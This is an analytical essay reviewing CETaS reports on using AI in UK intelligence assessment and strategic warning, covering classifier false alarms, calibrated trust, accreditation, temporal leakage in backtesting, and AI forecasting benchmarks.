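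Past consistency is a weak guide to future performance when conditions change. The report cites a study that found machine learning models degraded over time in 91% of cases, as new data diverged from their training data. People who run fake accounts would speed up this decline if they worked out what the classifier looks for. The team left deliberate attacks on AI systems for future research, which is a large omission for a scheme meant to cover subjects like election interference.

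The single rating is also used for both the Yardstick phrase and the confidence statement, which British analysts are supposed to keep separate. In the example, the 15% belongs in the probability, and doubts about whether the developers' test posts resembled those in this election belong in the confidence statement. American agencies already have trouble with this distinction. A paper from the National Intelligence University, which teaches US intelligence staff, describes analysts and readers confused about what a confidence level means, and critics who think it gives a false sense of precision.

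Language models fit the scheme less well than classifiers do. Testers can count how often a classifier mislabels a post, but a language model's summary can be correct in every sentence and still omit the one report that mattered. Checking those sentences won't reveal the omission.

### The duty to use AI

Hughes and colleagues argue that agencies also take a risk if they avoid AI. There is now more material that might be relevant than people can read, and AI can find patterns that they would miss. The report concludes that if AI demonstrably provides insights that other methods can't, choosing not to use it breaches the standard that assessments be comprehensive. One participant thought that being unable to use AI on the growing volume of data could eventually lead to "intelligence failure".

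The argument is sound on the condition that AI first proves its worth. The standard covers all available sources, and a document that nobody has time to open is available in name only. But *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* also tells analysts to consider the quality, credibility and reliability of what they use, and using a poor AI tool does not make an agency's analysis more comprehensive. The report's executive summary omits the condition and says only that not using AI risks breaching the standard.

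A duty to use AI is also different from a duty to rely on it. The report concludes that a strategic decision should not be based solely on a complex system whose reasoning people can't interpret. Research participants expected such systems to be useful earlier in the process, with interpretable reporting used to corroborate their output before a high-stakes decision.

### The six recommendations

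The report recommends that:

1. PHIA write guidance with standard terms for AI's limitations and a threshold for telling readers that AI contributed to an assessment.
2. Assessment bodies keep the main text readable for non-specialists and provide technical detail on request, for example in an annex.
3. The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy, which trains analysts, work out what AI training they need and develop it with the assessment bodies.
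4. Government offer decision-makers and their staff basic briefings on AI and on how agencies check it, to "build their trust" in the resulting assessments.
5. The JIO and the National Security Secretariat arrange short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes decisions that rest on AI-enriched intelligence.
6. Government create a formal accreditation programme with minimum requirements for robustness, security, transparency and records of bias. Individual organisations would test whether a system suits a specific problem, and the programme would accredit their testing processes.

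The threshold in the first recommendation is hard to set. If analysts use AI only to help corroborate a source, mentioning it may distract the reader, and one interviewee feared that details about a tool would make decision-makers give it more weight. Most participants thought a finished assessment would usually need to mention only that AI had contributed. But a minister should know when an error in the AI's output would invalidate the whole judgement.

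The case for briefings draws on the official Covid-19 inquiry, which heard that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had struggled to understand key terms, statistics and graphs. The 15% result in the classifier example surprises many people at first, and an expert could explain it in a few minutes. But the briefings are optional, so an overconfident minister might skip them.

### Building trust or teaching people when to trust

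The fourth recommendation aims to increase trust. In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a paper from an American national laboratory, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) argue for calibrated trust rather than simply high or low trust. People with calibrated trust rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. In the classifier example, training that only made officials more trusting would lead them to accept more of the 495 false alarms. Training in calibration would teach them to ask how common fakes are and what other evidence supports the flag.

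One of Hughes and colleagues' research questions is how to achieve an "appropriate level" of trust, and the briefings they propose would cover AI's limitations. But they also expect officials to demand less assurance as they grow more comfortable with AI, until briefings may become unnecessary. Officials can become comfortable with AI by using a chatbot at home, without learning whether a classifier works on this year's election. A better reason to stop the briefings would be a test in which officials reliably told good AI findings from bad ones.

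Dreslin and Baweja review research in which disclosing an AI system's uncertainty helped people understand its limitations and reduced the trust they lost when it failed. Users benefited most when they also learned why the system was uncertain, which favours a written confidence statement over a rating alone. Dreslin and Baweja also describe a study in which intelligence analysts interpreted expressions of uncertainty inconsistently in every format, verbal or visual. Since professionals have this difficulty, ministers will probably still have it after one introductory briefing.

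Accreditation could distort trust in AI. The same review cites evidence that certificates increase novices' trust but may reduce the trust of experts who see them as marketing. Officials who already feel unable to question a system might be even less likely to question one that is accredited.

### What government has done since

The report came out on 23 April 2024 alongside a UK government news release, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*. In the release, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised to "carefully consider" the findings. The release also referred to an existing framework on generative AI for people working in government, but it did not commit anyone to the report's six recommendations. Dowden's government lost office that July.

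PHIA published *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* and *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* in March 2025, eleven months after the report. Neither mentions AI, although the standards tell analysts to record any methods they use and allow them to refer to those methods in the finished product. That covers AI use in principle, but leaves each analyst or organisation to decide when to disclose it. American analysts face a similar gap, and the Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, suggested it may be time to re-examine the US analytic standards in light of AI tools.

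PHIA does not appear to have published the AI guidance that CETaS recommended. The Joint Intelligence Organisation lists crowd forecasting and the impact of emerging technologies among its projects, but not the recommended guidance, training review or briefings. It may have done some of this internally. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, found that agencies use AI almost entirely in secret, so the lack of a public document is only weak evidence of inaction.

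More is known about accreditation. In the January 2026 CETaS paper *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues drew on 15 interviews with government bodies and companies. They found that national security organisations built up their own assurance because they adopted AI early, when few outside firms could test it. These organisations still do most of their assurance themselves and use external tools for a few specialised tasks. One interviewee said the sector generally did this well, but outsiders can't easily check because the agencies' work is secret.

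GCHQ has released its tool Bailo as open-source software. Bailo stores models with model cards, which are standard records of a model's training data, intended use and limitations. Each card goes through a technical review and then a policy review. This process resembles the part of the sixth recommendation that assigns testing to individual organisations. The 2024 report may not have prompted it, because the agencies had been developing their methods for about five years.

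The other part, formal accreditation, is still missing. Karner and colleagues found no independent organisation with the authority and legitimacy to inspect and approve AI systems for defence and security. Interviewees complained that government bodies did not know about good practice elsewhere in government, which a shared programme might have fixed. One interviewee wanted government to set the criteria, companies to test their systems against them, and government to validate the results. This is close to what CETaS proposed in 2024.

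The government's technology department plans a related scheme to certify the people and firms that provide AI assurance, and Karner and colleagues want it to reflect the needs of each sector. Certification would help an agency choose a competent tester, but it would not show that a particular system was fit for intelligence assessment. Testers also need access to information about the system. The UK government's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, which describes an earlier CETaS method for checking AI that agencies buy, warns that suppliers may be reluctant to share all the relevant information.

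In October 2026 ministers backed "AI verification", which means checking companies' claims about how they developed and tested their systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said details would follow in the coming months. That work concerns advanced AI in general, and accreditors of intelligence tools would also have to decide what to measure. The classifier whose flags are wrong 85% of the time would meet a 95% accuracy requirement.

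## The 2025 report on using AI to warn of wars and crises

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) proposed that the American and British intelligence communities together build a system to predict wars and coups. Such a system is hard to build and test because there are few past examples, whereas a classifier of fake posts can be tested on thousands. CETaS produced the report with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank. Balakrishnan, SCSP's director for intelligence, was previously a political analyst at the CIA, according to the Defense Writers Group's *“Applying AI to Strategic Warning” discussion* (2025).

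The team reviewed three years of literature, examined commercial tools, and interviewed academics, people in industry, and British and American officials who produce or use conflict models. Knack and Balakrishnan had published a longer version of the technology survey in November 2024 as *The State of AI for Strategic Warning*. Many of the 2025 report's claims rest on a single interview. The footnotes give only the type of participant and the month, so readers can't tell whether two claims come from the same person.

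The main finding was that no AI system could consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints, or forecast their consequences, with high accuracy. The team mention two apparent successes: the company Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the US military's Raven Sentry predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. They don't say how many false alarms either system raised, and without that number a few correct predictions are weak evidence of accuracy.

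### Three kinds of model

Balakrishnan and colleagues found three kinds of model in use, each with its own time window:

| What the model predicts | Time window | Typical data |
|---|---|---|
| How unstable a country is, as a score | Years | Large datasets on many countries |
| The outcome of an expected event, such as an election | Months | Polls and socioeconomic indicators |
| Where an event will happen | Days to weeks | Satellite images, social media and news |

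These time windows are approximate. The report's text gives weeks as the usual window for outcome models, but its table gives months. Some sellers of instability scores claim to forecast two years ahead. Location models often forecast a week ahead or less, and agencies use them for a few closely watched places such as Ukraine and the Taiwan Strait.

More specific predictions give less notice. A minister can learn two years in advance that a country is fragile, or a few days in advance where troops are likely to go. Ministers would most like a prediction that is both early and specific, but none of the three offers that. Some interviewees thought this mattered less than it seems, because they believed the purpose of strategic warning is to tell policymakers that the situation has changed.

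### Scarce data and unpredictable people

The first obstacle is a lack of data. Weather forecasters have plenty of data, and even a cyclone is an extension of an ordinary storm. Wars have fewer precedents and less regular causes, and in some regions nobody collects the relevant data. According to the report, most repositories hold dozens or hundreds of samples, but a good model might need data on tens of thousands of conflicts and crises.

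Having so few cases also makes a model hard to check. Suppose a model gives each of 20 countries a 10% chance of a coup this year when the true chance is 5%. It would predict an average of two coups a year instead of the true average of one. But even if the model were right, about 39% of years would have one coup or none, so it could take most of a decade to notice that its estimates were twice the true risk.

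The second obstacle is that individuals start crises. Leaders act on impulse or hide their intentions, and even good secret intelligence may not reveal what they will do. Other people become important only when they act, like the fruit seller who set himself on fire and triggered the Arab Spring. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that "digital twins", or simulated copies of particular leaders, could get "very close" to their thinking, but offer no evidence for this.

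They therefore favoured two uses that don't require predicting when a crisis will happen. One is tracking risk indicators with more data, so that analysts notice changes in countries they rarely watch. Analysts still have to interpret the indicators, because bread subsidies, for instance, matter more to stability in Egypt and oil matters more in Nigeria.

The other is generating scenarios immediately after a shock. If a president died suddenly in a country that nobody was following closely, a language model could quickly set out possible successors and how the army and neighbouring countries might react. Balakrishnan and colleagues add that generative AI is less susceptible to human cognitive biases. CETaS had warned a year earlier that models can repeat the biases of their training data, so speed is the better argument for using them this way.

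### The sceptics and the reply

Some interviewees were deeply sceptical that AI would ever predict conflicts years ahead or identify exactly when one would break out. Instability scores may also add little to what experts already know. Most policymakers would say they didn't need a model to predict that Denmark will be stable in two years and Niger will not. Some experts thought that people on the ground could spot a new conflict more efficiently than AI.

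Balakrishnan and colleagues accept much of this. They expect the output to be data for an analyst, not finished intelligence, and argue that even a slightly earlier alert can be valuable. They add that the technology is improving and that a Chinese warning system "could be on the horizon". The argument about China is the weakest. They infer it from China's general progress in AI, and elsewhere in the report they suggest that adversaries might waste resources "chasing the unachievable". If such a system is unachievable, a Chinese attempt to build one would be no reason to do the same.

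### The three-phase plan

To build the dataset in Phase 1, agencies would collect existing measurements, such as weather and stock prices, and less conventional material, such as dating-app data that reveal where troops are. They would also record what leaders believe and how they reason. Analysts would label all this with a shared vocabulary of conditions, trends, triggers and tipping points. In the Tunisian case, unemployment might be a condition, rising anger a trend and the fruit seller's death a trigger. A tipping point comes when conditions favour major destabilisation. But labellers often learn which protests mattered only afterwards, so their labels can add knowledge of the outcome to the training data.

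In Phase 2, separate models would assist analysts. Companies would build large models of whole regions from public data, and agencies would build smaller ones from classified material, using the most secret data only for models of specific individuals. Analysts with the right clearances would compare the outputs. The models would stay separate because merging all the data in one place would make both security and traceability difficult. Over time, using the models to test theories of war against each other would produce a "standard model of conflict", which the team compare to the way physics explains atoms.

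Phase 3 would combine everything in one simulation and run it thousands of times to see how wars might start. It would need the standard model, more capable AI agents, better mathematics for establishing causes, and synthetic data to supplement the historical record. Synthetic wars would follow the theory used to generate them, so they could not show that the theory was wrong. While describing Phase 3, the team write that smaller and more focused models are "architecturally the better choice", which is an argument for stopping at Phase 2.

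The staffing and cost estimates are analogies. Balakrishnan and colleagues had no comparable AI project to price, so they took figures from a 2019 Congressional Budget Office study of new American military space organisations:

| Phase | Comparable organisation | Staff | Start-up cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Data | Policy directorate | 40–300 | Under $10 million | $10–60 million |
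| 2. Suite of models | Development and acquisition agency | 1,200–1,300 | $220–560 million | $240–460 million |
| 3. Simulation | Combatant command | 400–600 | $520–1,060 million | $80–120 million |

These figures show what an organisation of a certain size might cost, but they leave out the most expensive item, the computing that Phase 3 would need. The report quotes industry estimates of $10 billion for a frontier model by 2026 and $100 billion for a computing cluster in 2027, and adds that even these sums might not be enough. The team hope that private companies will pay for much of the development.

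They also want allies to share the cost, either between Britain and America or across the Five Eyes. The Stack's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI essential to head off global shocks* said this might be "a forlorn hope" because America was becoming more isolationist. America's decision in June 2026 to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models, though temporary, strengthens that doubt.

### Why replaying history is a weak test

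Government interviewees suggested checking whether the models could have predicted Pearl Harbor, 9/11 or the Arab Spring from what analysts knew at the time. This is a poor test of a language model because its training data include many histories of Pearl Harbor, a problem researchers call temporal leakage.

Telling the model to ignore what happened later does not solve this problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models more than 470 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some answers were in the models' training data, and others came too late to be included. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, probably because the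 press covers elections and wars so heavily.

The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. They used the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier, scored 0.204, although it did slightly better than DeepSeek on questions whose answers could not have been in either model's training data.

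Reading the model's reasoning doesn't help much either. Models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned later events in their explanations, yet they had larger gaps than the other models.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses a simple formula to show that even partial leakage can badly distort a test. Suppose leaked knowledge moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from the probability the model would have given without leakage to the true outcome. The error is then multiplied by (1 − *w*), so the squared error falls by a share of *w*(2 − *w*). If a model without leakage would have given an attack a 10% chance and the attack happened, its Brier score, or squared error, would be 0.81. If *w* is one half, the forecast rises to 55% and the score falls by three quarters, to about 0.20.

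Zhang and Stadie find that leakage is worst for outcomes that surprised forecasters at the time and are well covered in the training data. Pearl Harbor meets both conditions. For recent events, testers can estimate the leakage by comparing a model with a similar one whose training data ended earlier. They can't do this for Pearl Harbor, because every current frontier model's training data run far past 1941.

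Developers can reduce the problem. In *TEMPO* (2026), researchers trained models to use only evidence from before a given date, which cut leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. Their tasks concerned shares, salaries and court cases, whose outcomes are much less famous than the attack on Pearl Harbor. Giving the model a search engine restricted to old pages creates another risk, because later events can influence which pages rank highly. In one example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became central to debate only later, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

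A statistical model trained from scratch on old figures avoids most of this, though its designers may still choose indicators with hindsight. Testing any kind of model only on famous disasters has another flaw, because a system that always predicted disaster would pass. For Phase 3, Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest including conflicts that never broke out, which such a system would get wrong.

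### How well AI forecast by 2026

Asking about the future avoids leakage, because nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions of this kind. According to Epoch AI, it takes some from prediction markets and generates others from databases, including ACLED's records of armed conflict.

In October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that models would catch up in late 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

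Good Judgment, which employs many superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. Another objection is that an entrant could do well on the market questions by copying the current market price, which comes with each question. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price by August.

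Results from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus answer the first objection, because professionals and AI systems compete there on the same live questions. In the second quarter of 2025, when the CETaS report came out, a team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the difference had fallen to 0.26 points by summer 2026, which is not statistically significant. In September an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

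The 2025 finding is therefore out of date for ordinary questions about world events, but it may still hold for surprises. Someone has to think of a tournament question before anyone can forecast it, and nobody would have asked about a Tunisian fruit seller. A good average over hundreds of questions is also weak evidence of how well a model forecasts the few rare events that matter most to a warning system. Alexander (2026) adds in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that it is unclear how well the models' success carries over to conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the risk of a market crash. Ministers need such answers when they choose between policies.

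The progress also weakens the case for starting with data, as the plan does. Balakrishnan and colleagues expected better data to overcome many of the technical obstacles, with less need for further AI research. But general-purpose models, with specialised software around them, improved forecasting before anyone had labelled tens of thousands of conflicts. Agencies could now test such systems on live questions about neglected countries before paying for Phase 1. They would still need their own data where public information is poor.

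### When a model only has to be thought-provoking

One academic told the team that Phase 2 models need not be accurate, and the report adopts the view that "they simply have to be thought-provoking for the analyst". This is reasonable for a model that suggests scenarios, since an analyst can discard a bad idea, but not for a risk score. CETaS had also argued in 2024 for accrediting AI systems against minimum standards. Balakrishnan and colleagues do want performance metrics and a document for each model setting out its limitations. They could have resolved the conflict by requiring accuracy only from models that produce probabilities.

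Accuracy also matters when analysts combine models. The report assumes that several models with different views of the world will help correct each other's biases. In the Metaculus tournament, the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but Wilson found that a team of all 274 trailed them by about 12 points. Diversity did not make up for the weaker bots, so an agency has to know which models are accurate before it combines them.

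Provocative output can also do harm once it reaches policymakers. Balakrishnan and colleagues worry that policymakers who get a warning early will think it can wait. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, raises the opposite danger, that "warning" may "outrun understanding". Its example is China's military exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, when governments in the region watched for signs of escalation. A false alarm at such a time could itself cause escalation.

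### The April 2026 report on AI beyond larger models

A year after the strategic warning report, CETaS examined where AI progress might come from. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) reported that CETaS researchers identified 15 emerging approaches, including new model designs, training methods and hardware. They thought future breakthroughs were unlikely to come from scale alone and expected gains from combining approaches, especially in tool use, system design and post-training, which is the further training a model gets after learning from large amounts of text. AI that automates research could speed this up by exploring many approaches at once.

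CETaS advised the government to:

- monitor new approaches and set up a permanent team from several disciplines to assess AI for national security;
- build skills in engineering large models as well as in narrower specialisms;
- invest in secure test environments and shared access to experimental hardware;
- speed up adoption, particularly in high-value sectors, and remove barriers in the public sector.

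It also wanted more secure channels for sharing information with AI companies.

The premise is less radical than the headline suggests, because CETaS expected access to large-scale computing to keep separating leading countries from the rest and did not say that scaling had stopped working. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a similar situation, in which larger models keep improving while researchers such as Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, bet on different designs. LeCun's design would predict a compressed, abstract version of the data instead of each word or pixel.

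AI forecasting fits the CETaS view fairly well. The best forecasters are usually specialised systems, but Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. Combining techniques improves forecasts, but if a government takes a year to buy a specialised system, an ordinary chatbot may be better than that system by the time it arrives.

A new approach might not help countries with little computing power either. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. The large companies now have the computers, so they could scale up a new design much faster. The government would then have less time to react, which strengthens the case for a permanent assessment team. A British laboratory that invented the next approach also might not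 keep its lead for long.
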